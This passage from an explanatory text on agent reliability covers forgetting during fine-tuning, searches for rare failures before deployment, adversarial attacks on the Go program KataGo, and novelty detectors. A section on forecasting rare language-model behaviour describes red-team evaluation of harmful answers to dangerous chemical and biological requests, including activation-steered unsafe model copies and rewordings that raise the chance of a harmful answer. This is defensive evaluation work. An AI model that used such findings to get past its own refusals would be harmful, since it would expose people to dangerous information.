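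Repeated accidents are consistent with forgetting, but they don't prove it. Lipton and colleagues note that this kind of learning can also oscillate for other reasons when it uses a neural network. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested for forgetting more directly in *Trial without Error* by turning learning off.

Saunders and colleagues made the bottom of the screen in Pong a forbidden zone. For about four hours, a person watched the agent and blocked every move into the zone. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. The agent received a penalty for each attempt, larger than anything it could win in an episode, so trying was never worthwhile. Even after it had mastered Pong, the agent still tried to enter the zone about once every 100 episodes.

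Such attempts could also come from chance, because the agent sampled its actions from the policy's probabilities. Saunders and colleagues therefore tested the agent with and without this randomness, and with learning on and off. The table gives the number of attempts per 1,000 episodes.

| How the agent chooses | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 12 | 3 |
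| Always the most probable action | 79 | 0 |

Turning off learning reduced the agent's attempts at forbidden moves, but removing only the randomness didn't, which strongly suggests that the agent was forgetting. While it was learning, the probability of a forbidden move varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

That range makes it risky to freeze a policy before release. Freezing stops further forgetting, but any dangerous behaviour in the policy at that moment becomes permanent. Developers can check for this by starting the frozen agent just outside the forbidden zone many times. They can't rely on its average score, because one attempt to enter the zone in 100 episodes hardly affects it.

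These experiments used networks that are tiny by today's standards, but in principle the loop doesn't depend on network size. A version of it has since appeared in language models.

### Skills lost before the agent needs them

By 2024, developers often fine-tuned a trained agent, that is, trained it further for a new task. Wołczyk and colleagues found that an agent could lose a useful skill during fine-tuning just because the skill was needed late in the task. While the agent practises only the beginning, the updates overwrite what it knew about the end.

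The experiment used NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time it is played. The pre-trained agent had learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. The agent seldom got past the first level, so early fine-tuning gave it almost no practice on deeper ones. The table shows average scores over 1,000 games.

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
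| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing important weights | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal on AutoAscend's games | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with rehearsal on the agent's own games | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the agent's score by 88%, leaving it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. Both forms of rehearsal train the agent to keep choosing the actions the pre-trained agent would choose, but they use different games to do this. The better form reached twice the pre-trained agent's score, which was a record for a neural network in this version of the game.

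To check that deeper levels were the problem, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend first reached level 4, and had the fine-tuned agents continue from there. Performance fell rapidly under plain fine-tuning, while rehearsal preserved it. They did the same for a level where the player solves a box-pushing puzzle. There, rehearsal on the agent's own games worked less well than rehearsal on AutoAscend's games, because the agent's own games never reached the puzzle early in fine-tuning.

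In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of connected rooms, an agent was pre-trained on Room 7 and everything after it, then fine-tuned on the whole game. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The agent got back to Room 7 after about 20 million steps and began to improve there, but never regained its original level. With rehearsal on stored games, or with a penalty on weight changes, its success rate in the room stayed about the same throughout.

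Wołczyk and colleagues isolated the cause with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object round a wall, in that order. The arm had already mastered the last two tasks. During plain fine-tuning, its success rate at pushing round the wall fell to zero within 100,000 steps, and by the end it did almost no better than an arm trained from scratch. With rehearsal, it completed all four tasks 80% of the time. When the two familiar tasks came first instead, plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting.

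Retention also has drawbacks. An agent that has to keep behaving as before will also keep its bad behaviors. Rehearsal on the agent's own games failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and with the robot arm, because it made the agent copy the old policy in places where that policy had never trained.

### Language models and the choice of training method

Developers of language models also rely on fine-tuning, usually in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task with each method and tested them on others, including mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests.

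The table shows their results for two models in percentage points. The tasks were to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer general knowledge questions (MMLU) and solve an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). "Gain" is the improvement on the task the model trained on, and "loss" is the average decline on the other tasks. A negative loss means the other tasks improved slightly.

| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss |
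|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in all six cases, usually by a wide margin. It also improved more on IFEval, so some of the difference there may come from learning more of the new task. That can't explain the result on Countdown, where supervised training improved less and forgot far more.

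Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, addressed this by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing those that had become equally good at the new task. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of what the models could already do, in three language tasks and in a robot task where a model learned to pick up a can and risked forgetting how to open and close drawers.

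Both teams attribute the reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning to the model training on its own current answers. These answers are already fairly probable under the model, so training only needs to shift the probabilities a little. Correct answers from another source may be improbable under the model, and learning to reproduce them takes larger changes. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on answers from the model's original version still caused severe forgetting, but generating fresh answers before each pass through the data removed most of it.

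The teams disagree about what predicts forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y | x) · log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, x is a question from the new task, and the sum runs over possible answers y. Averaged over questions, this number accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, a network had to label digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer, so the researchers could work out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. However, Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't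 always hold in their experiments.

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* traces the difference to style.

The 2026 paper analyses a simple linear classifier and shows that supervised training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. This happens because the model also learns the wording preferences in the examples, which can shift its decisions on earlier tasks.

Training supervised models with a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but slows learning. Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth and found less forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same performance on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. The model may have had too little training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found in small models that, at low learning rates, the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to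 the rate. By that rule, a tenth of the rate needs ten times as many steps, but Chen and colleagues used only five times as many.

### Forgetting during reinforcement learning itself

Reinforcement learning may preserve a model's other abilities but still make it forget some of what it is being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in language models trained on problems in logic, mathematics and programming. The set of problems never changed, so any forgetting had to come from the training process.

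The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are right, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Mastered problems therefore stop contributing to training, much as accidents disappear from a careful agent's experience, and later updates can erode the model's skill at them.

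If the model has only partly forgotten the skill, some answers will be wrong, the differences will no longer be zero, and it can relearn. But if it has forgotten so much that every answer is wrong, the differences are zero again and it can't relearn from these answers. The player in Adventure Seeker relearned the danger by falling off the hill, whereas the language model may never recover the skill.

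To measure forgetting, Shen and colleagues applied the checkpoint test to each problem, subtracted the model's current success rate from its best success rate at any checkpoint so far, and averaged the differences over all problems. This average somewhat overstates forgetting, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high, but the bias should be similar for the models they compared.

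The next experiment isolated the effect of order by using the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. In all six combinations of model and subject, the original order caused more forgetting (4.7 to 12.4 percentage points) than the shuffled order (2.8 to 7.2).

The largest difference came from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that was learning to program. In the original order, its success rates peaked on average 41.8 points above where they started but fell 12.4 points by the end, for a net gain of 29.4. With shuffled answers, they peaked lower, at 37.5 points above the start, but fell only 4.3, for a net gain of 33.2. The model's overall score rose in both cases, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the forgetting.

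Shuffling isn't possible in a real run, because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead mixed earlier successes into the current training, as in the rehearsal methods for NetHack. In the supervised experiment, this reduced forgetting in all six combinations, although the single-attempt success rate fell slightly in three of them. In reinforcement learning, it also reduced forgetting, and the final success rate was equal or higher.

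### Whether larger models remove the problem

Marek and colleagues cite estimates that current language models can typically store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store between 1.5 and 3 megabytes. They trained models of this size on English and Spanish text. A model trained until it stopped improving couldn't do well in both languages at once, whatever the mix of the two in the training data. This is direct evidence of limited capacity, because the training data included both languages throughout.

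They then compared two models of the same size, one first trained on 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter and the other on 17,000. They trained both further on Spanish, penalizing each model for changing its predictions on text it had generated. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model had almost no spare capacity, so every improvement in Spanish made its English worse.

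Developers can also use this result to tell overwriting from limited capacity when an earlier checkpoint performs better. They can repeat the later training while rehearsing the old skill. If the model then manages both skills, it had enough capacity, and the original training overwrote the old skill. If it still can't keep both, it is probably too small.

Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes until they were equally good at predicting English, then taught them Spanish, and the larger ones lost less English. But rehearsal made a bigger difference than size. A model with 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one task after another. It completely lost the earlier skills without rehearsal but lost nothing with it, so the forgetting in that case wasn't caused by a lack of capacity.

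Wołczyk and colleagues found no clear relation between network size and forgetting in their robot arm, using networks of two to four layers with 256 to 1,024 units each. The two results may be compatible because the arm had only four tasks to learn. Even the smallest network may have had spare capacity, in which case adding more would make little difference.

It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest language models, since none of these comparisons included models with more than 8 billion parameters. Size alone is also a poor guide to spare capacity. Marek and colleagues note that developers now train some small models, designed to run with little compute, on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. That is more than three times the ratio at which the small model in Marek and colleagues' own experiments ran out of capacity.

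### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. An agent with such a network may visit a situation thousands of times without improving, which can look like limited capacity. To tell the two problems apart, developers can train a fresh network of the same size on the same data. If the fresh network learns and the old one doesn't, the old one had enough capacity but had lost plasticity.

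Protecting old skills can have a similar effect. When Marek and colleagues strongly penalized changes to the old predictions, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target level in Spanish within 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, every model reached that level, but with severe forgetting. The models could therefore still learn, but the strong penalty prevented them from reaching the target.

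Wołczyk and colleagues saw something similar with their penalty on weight changes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned faster with the penalty than with plain fine-tuning, but its score levelled off lower. The robot arm tended to fail with the penalty when its network had two layers, and the researchers suspect that the penalty made such a small network too rigid to learn the new tasks. Rehearsal worked at every network size they tried, probably because it restricts what the agent does in familiar situations and leaves the weights free to change.

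## Searches for unknown situations before deployment

Tests such as comparing saved checkpoints start from a suspected failure. For example, a developer who suspects that the robot handles oil badly runs it on oil. Developers also need to find failures that nobody suspects, which they can do by searching the training environment.

Before deployment, developers can reset a simulator after a crash, start the agent in any state they like, and run the same scene a thousand times to see how often it ends badly. They also have the training log, which records every failure. A deployed agent lacks these advantages. A robot at work, for example, can't choose the order in which it meets situations or undo a collision.

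### A failure predictor built from weaker agents

Picking test cases at random wastes most of these advantages. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured this waste on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car round randomly generated tracks, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid that had to stay on its feet from a random starting pose. After about 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. At that rate, it would take more than 300,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, so testing would have taken more episodes than training.

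Their alternative starts with a failure predictor f(x), a network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from starting condition x (a track shape or a pose). The network needs examples of failure to learn this, and the finished humanoid rarely fails. Earlier versions of the same agent fell far more often, and the training log already contains those falls. For each episode, the predictor receives the starting condition, how far training had got, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore, and learns to predict whether the episode ended in failure. Uesato and colleagues left out data from the start of training, when the agents failed all the time.

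A toy case shows why failures of early versions of an agent can help find situations where the final version fails. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g is the difficulty of starting situation x and h is the weakness of version θ of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples of failure for learning g in the same number of runs. The final version's h remains hard to estimate, but the search doesn't need it, because h is the same for every starting situation and so doesn't change their ranking.

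The search then runs as follows.

1. Draw starting conditions at random from the training distribution, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Compute f for each, which is much cheaper than running an episode.
3. Run the agent from the start with the highest f.
4. If it doesn't fail, go back to step 1.

If the predictor were perfect, the quickest method would be to run the single worst start repeatedly. The fresh draws protect against a predictor that is wrong about which start is worst. The table gives median results over five agents of each kind.

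| Cost of finding one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing, episodes | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Search with the predictor, episodes | 5 | 33 |
| Random testing, time | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Search with the predictor, time | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

The predictor took 5 minutes to train for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. With training time included, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

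Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method: they reran the finished agent from the starts that had made it fail during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. But one of the five agents had learned to cope with every start in its log while still falling from others, so replaying the log would never have found these failures.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

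A developer can't read the failure rate off such a search, because the search picks hard cases on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight that depends on how strongly the search favoured it. The developers draw a start x at random and keep it with probability √f(x), and they run the agent only from the starts they keep. After T runs, the estimate is

(average of √f(x) over random starts) × (1/T) Σ Cₜ / √f(xₜ)

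where Cₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues proved that, if f is exact, the square root gives the least variable estimate.

Suppose the predictor correctly estimates that the warehouse robot fails 25% of the time on wet floors and 0.01% of the time on dry ones, and that 1% of starts have wet floors. The square roots of these failure rates are 0.5 and 0.01, so the developers keep half of the wet starts they draw and one in a hundred of the dry ones. About a third of the runs then begin on wet floors. In 1,000 runs, the robot fails on wet floors about 84 times, and each of those failures counts as 2. Failures on dry floors count as 100 each but are so rare that they add only about 7 on average. The total is about 175. Dividing by 1,000 runs and multiplying by 0.0149, the share of drawn starts that the developers kept, gives the true failure rate of 0.26%. A thousand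 random runs would have produced only two or three failures from which to estimate that rate.

In the experiments, an estimate within a factor of three of the true value, with 95% confidence, took 750 episodes for driving, compared with 11,000 with random testing. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000. These reductions are much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because a good estimate requires sampling every kind of failure, not just the easiest one to trigger.

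The estimate is unbiased even when the predictor is inaccurate, provided f is never zero where the agent can fail. But this only means that the estimate is right on average over many evaluations, and a developer does only one. Suppose the predictor puts the risk on oil at one in a million when the robot in fact always skids. The developers will then keep only one in 1,000 of the spills they draw. Most evaluations will contain no spill and underestimate the failure rate. Occasionally one will contain a spill, which counts as 1,000 failures, and will greatly overestimate the rate.

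The method relies on earlier versions of the agent failing in ways that resemble the final version's failures, and Uesato and colleagues say that it is insufficient when they don't. The failures can differ when the agent forgets something it had learned. If a robot steered round oil spills through most of its training but lost the skill near the end, its log will contain many spills that it avoided, and a predictor trained on that log will direct the search away from oil. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing, but these extra tests find only what random testing would have found on its own.

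They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing identified. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last version, which developers would naturally release, was not the safest.

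### Later searches on robots

The 2018 method chooses only how an episode starts. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lets an adversary influence the environment at every step, for example by moving a patch of lava in a gridworld, and gives each step its own weight to correct for that influence. This method estimated a failure rate of about 4 in 1,000 from 552 episodes, where random testing needed 19,306. The reduction in steps was smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884, because the steered episodes lasted longer.

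Rare failures are still hard to find by testing, even as robots have improved. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a controller for the four-legged robot Go2 fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, 50 trials on a physical robot have about a 2% chance of showing at least one failure. The remedy is again importance sampling, with weights that multiply over the steps of a run.

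*BlinkMimic* (2026), which trains a humanoid to copy recorded movements, raises a doubt about using training logs at all. During training the policy adds noise to its actions and the simulator varies its physics, so some of the logged failures come from the noise and would never occur in deployment. Other failures occur only under deployment conditions, and the log contains little information about them. Uesato and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving their predictor the agent's noise level as an input, but this doesn't add the failures missing from the log. *BlinkMimic* therefore uses a separate simulator to run the deployable version of the policy through the whole library of movements every 125 training iterations, without the training noise, and records where it falls. In training, 15% of restarts then begin at those points or up to about ten seconds earlier, because a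 fall usually develops from an earlier drift.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A language model's prompt is much like a robot's starting condition, and the model's answer is random in the same way as the robot's run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to use a test on a few hundred prompts to predict a model's behavior in a deployment with many thousands. For each prompt they measured p, the probability that the model gives a bad answer, which can be well above zero even if no bad answer turns up in the test. They then extrapolated from only the ten worst prompts, those with the highest p. Their method assumes that, among the worst prompts, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

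Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, p will be about 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000. A developer whose test produced no bad answers could still conclude that a large deployment would probably produce some.

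Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models that were current in 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case in deployments of up to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it can still distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.001%, and release decisions often depend on that difference.

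Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured p itself with less computation. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely answer, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful. The 74% may be somewhat inflated, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would produce many of these cases through its errors alone.

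To avoid sampling 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. The copy plays the same role as the early versions of the humanoid in 2018. It produces the rare answers often, so they weighted each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have had only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an exact figure for one wording is of little use on its own.

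*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary test questions on which models now make almost no errors. The remaining errors cluster in certain kinds of question, so the method learns which kinds these are and samples mostly from them. It also mixes in ordinary questions so that no single error gets an enormous weight.

All these estimates hold for the distribution of cases that the developers specify. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If users start making new kinds of requests, a forecast based on earlier prompts doesn't cover them.

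### The rings that KataGo missed

Go is a severe test of searching in advance because its rules are complete and never change. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures an opponent's group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to its weights.

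The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games early by passing, which worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule and trained again. The next attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo reacted too late to save it. This attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search, and 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and amateurs beat it easily. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

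Rings are legal, so self-play could have produced these positions, but it rarely did. The weakness is therefore a case of poor exploration, and KataGo's developers could have found it before release by the same method. The later results are harder to classify. From December 2022, KataGo's training started a small share of its games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings on the board. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against it and tested two repairs of their own.

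| Repair | New attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer in place of a convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine-round version had practised against each attacker in turn and rarely lost to any of them. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version, won 81% of games when the nine-round version examined 512 positions per move. The same attacker won only 4% when its opponent examined 4,096 positions per move, so the retraining had helped somewhat. Most of the successful attacks again used rings, with differences in the ring's size or the stones inside it that would hardly matter to a person.

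Training had by now included many ring positions, so poor exploration no longer explains the losses very well. The network seems to have learned particular rings without learning what rings have in common, which is insufficient learning. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small patches, judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. The transformer doesn't build up its view that way, but it lost too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent with identical habits never punishes a shared mistake. They didn't test this by trying a different training scheme.

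In August 2026 KataGo's public training run switched to transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. Given the result in the table, the switch alone is no reason to think the rings are now safe.

Part of the difficulty is that finding attacks takes so much computing power. Over the nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search for game situations that an agent handles badly. MADRID uses less computing power and doesn't require training an attacker first. The paper presents it as faster and more general than the attack on KataGo, but a faster search would still leave the problem of getting the network to generalise from what the search finds.

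### Blind spots that need an outside view

All the searches described so far were limited to situations that the training environment could produce, and Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept theirs within the training distribution. By the two-worlds argument, no such search can reveal the ambulance missing from the driving simulator, so information about it has to come from outside the simulator.

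Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked for blind spots using comments from an overseer who could see the real situation and judge the agent's behaviour in it. The comments are hard to learn from because several real situations can look like the same state to the agent. One objection proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of approvals proves that it is safe. For example, an agent that can't tell ambulances from other cars may be approved many times before an ambulance comes by. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how unreliable the comments were, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in states on which the overseer had never commented.

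One test used the game FlappyBird, in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes. The agent trained in a version that rewarded flying high. In the altered version, some pipes were copper and flying high near them was dangerous, but the agent couldn't see what a pipe was made of. It could ask the overseer for help wherever the classifier predicted a blind spot. The table shows results with an overseer who objected only to seriously bad actions.

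| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations, after the overseer reviewed each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Learned from demonstrations, counting every difference as a warning | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from corrections of its own play | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because the agent flew towards the danger and the overseer stopped it there. A skilled demonstrator starts flying low well before a copper pipe and never shows what happens close to it. When the overseer reviewed those early differences from the agent's flight and judged them harmless, the agent learned that it had nothing to ask about. It then flew high and did worse than it would have without a classifier. Even the corrected agent closed only a little over half the gap between never asking and always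 asking.

The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. An agent with no concept of an ambulance may still register a large vehicle of an unusual colour, but a clean glass door in an otherwise normal-looking aisle might offer no such clue.

### States the agent never saw

A developer can also generate new situations. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a network to produce images like those in 10,000 frames of an agent's play. They then adjusted the network's input until the image had a chosen effect on the agent, such as making it expect a very low reward. In 73% of the images, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from the closest training frame, so these images were not copies.

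In Seaquest, a submarine game, Rupprecht and colleagues generated images in which the agent strongly favoured a given action. Many showed the oxygen nearly gone, which makes sense when the action is to go up for air, but so did many of the images for every other action. The agent had apparently not learned that it must surface. When they watched it play, most of its deaths were from suffocation. This is a gap in learning, and watching the game would also have revealed it, though more slowly.

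Rupprecht and colleagues' driving experiment is closer to environment change. The agent trained among "reasonable" pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The researchers then generated scenes for which the agent predicted poor results. These contained other cars, red lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They concluded that the agent had not learned to treat pedestrians as a danger. When they tested it among "distracted" pedestrians, who crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

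The training simulator could not have produced a distracted pedestrian, yet a search that started from its images led to the problem. This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because the search revealed only which situations the agent treats as dangerous. The researchers supplied the knowledge that people sometimes step into the road without looking, and they had to build the second simulator to confirm their suspicion. They had also designed the experiment with this flaw in mind, so it doesn't show that a developer who didn't already suspect the flaw would notice which images were missing. A generator trained on streets without ambulances also has no examples from which to produce one, however much the pixels of its images differ from those of the training images.

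### Widening the training environment

If the simulator covers too few conditions, developers can add more before training. In domain randomisation, each training episode uses different values for properties such as friction, weight, lighting and sensor noise. Developers hope that an agent that copes with hundreds of slightly different simulated warehouses will handle the real one as another variation. A policy that depends on one exact value of floor friction gets less reward under this training, so training favours more general policies.

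Some of the evidence is encouraging. Moving the coin in only 2% of CoinRun levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the tests, which cut the failure rate about twentyfold. They tested the agents on ordinary tracks, however, so the result shows that harder training makes an agent more reliable in familiar conditions, but not that it can cope with a changed environment.

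Training on a wider range of simulated conditions can make learning harder. *BlinkMimic* found that the policy could not learn some parts of its movements while the physics kept varying, and that training focused on the policy's failures kept practising those parts. *BlinkMimic* avoids this by focusing some of the practice on failures under deployment conditions, which works only if the developers know those conditions in advance. A small network may also run out of capacity as the variety grows, so adding conditions missing from the simulator can lead to insufficient learning.

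Developers can let a program choose some of the variations. MAESTRO, another method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trains agents for two-player games by choosing the environment and the opponent together, because a layout that is easy against one opponent may be hard against another. Such a program can find combinations that developers would not have thought to try.

A scenario generator can only combine the elements it has. One that varies shelves, lighting, floor friction and people can produce a warehouse nobody has imagined, but if all its materials are opaque, it will never produce a glass door until someone adds a transparent one. Even a generator that leaves nothing out is not enough by itself. The rules of Go allow every position KataGo will meet, but it kept losing games involving ring-shaped groups of stones after its developers had added such positions to its training.

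## Tests of whether an agent notices an unknown situation during deployment

Detection during deployment may be the developers' only chance to find an environment change, such as the new glass door in the warehouse. Unless someone tells them about the door, the first evidence of it comes when the robot reaches the aisle. Detection during deployment can also catch gaps in exploration and learning, but developers had a chance to find those before deployment.

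Most detectors compute a novelty signal, a number that should rise when a situation is unknown. When the signal passes a threshold, the system can stop, hand control to a simpler program or call a person.

### How novelty signals work

The most direct signal measures how far the current input is from the training data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a comparison of detectors, give a standard formula:

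distance = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the current set of sensor readings, μ is their average in training, and Σ describes how much the readings vary, separately and together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. With a single reading, the distance is roughly the square of how many standard deviations the reading is from its average. With several, it can also flag an odd combination of ordinary readings, such as high wheel power at low speed, which may mean that the robot is stuck. For camera images, developers can use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its training images and rebuild them. It usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so developers can use the rebuilding error as the distance.

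Another signal is disagreement among policies. Developers train several agents in the same environment from different random starting weights, then compare the probabilities the agents give to each action. If the agents learned in training what to do in a situation, they should mostly agree.

Developers can also keep one agent and train several networks to estimate its future reward. If three networks' estimates for a familiar aisle are 9, 10 and 11, the estimates' distances from their average add up to 2. If the estimates for a strange aisle are 2, 10 and 18, the distances add up to 16.

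The last common signal is the prediction error of a world model, a network that learns to predict the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. One version, which Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, draws many predictions from several networks and uses the smallest error:

error = min ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

where s′ is what the agent observed and ŝ′ is a prediction. Taking the minimum allows for chance. If boxes sometimes slip, some of the predictions will include a slip, so an ordinary slip doesn't cause an alarm.

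### A video-streaming agent with a simple fallback

Rotman and colleagues compared three of these signals in 2020, leaving out prediction error. Their agent, Pensieve, chooses one of six resolutions for each four-second piece of a video. Its score rises with picture quality and falls with pauses and sudden changes in quality. The fallback, Buffer-Based, is a simple rule that chooses the resolution according to how much video the player has stored.

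The network speeds came from six sources: a 3G network in Norway, a 4G network in Belgium and four artificial distributions. Training on each source and testing on each of the others gave 30 mismatched pairs.

For the input signal, the researchers summarised recent network speeds by their averages and standard deviations. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training data, then classified each sample as familiar or unfamiliar. Three unfamiliar samples in a row triggered the fallback. For the disagreement signals, they trained five agents or five value networks, dropped the two outputs furthest from the average, and measured how much the other three differed. The fallback took over when this measure fluctuated too much for long enough.

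A sensitive threshold can make any signal look safe on unfamiliar networks, but it removes Pensieve's advantage on familiar ones. Rotman and colleagues therefore adjusted the thresholds until all three protected versions scored the same on familiar networks. On those networks, Pensieve without protection beat the simple rule in all six tests, and the protected versions scored between the two.

On the mismatched networks, Pensieve alone usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing resolutions at random. All three signals improved its average, median and worst scores. The input signal gave the best average and worst-case scores. Value disagreement gave the highest single score, probably because it sometimes let Pensieve continue on an unfamiliar network where Pensieve still worked well. Policy disagreement gave a slightly better median than the others, but its average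 was below that of random choice.

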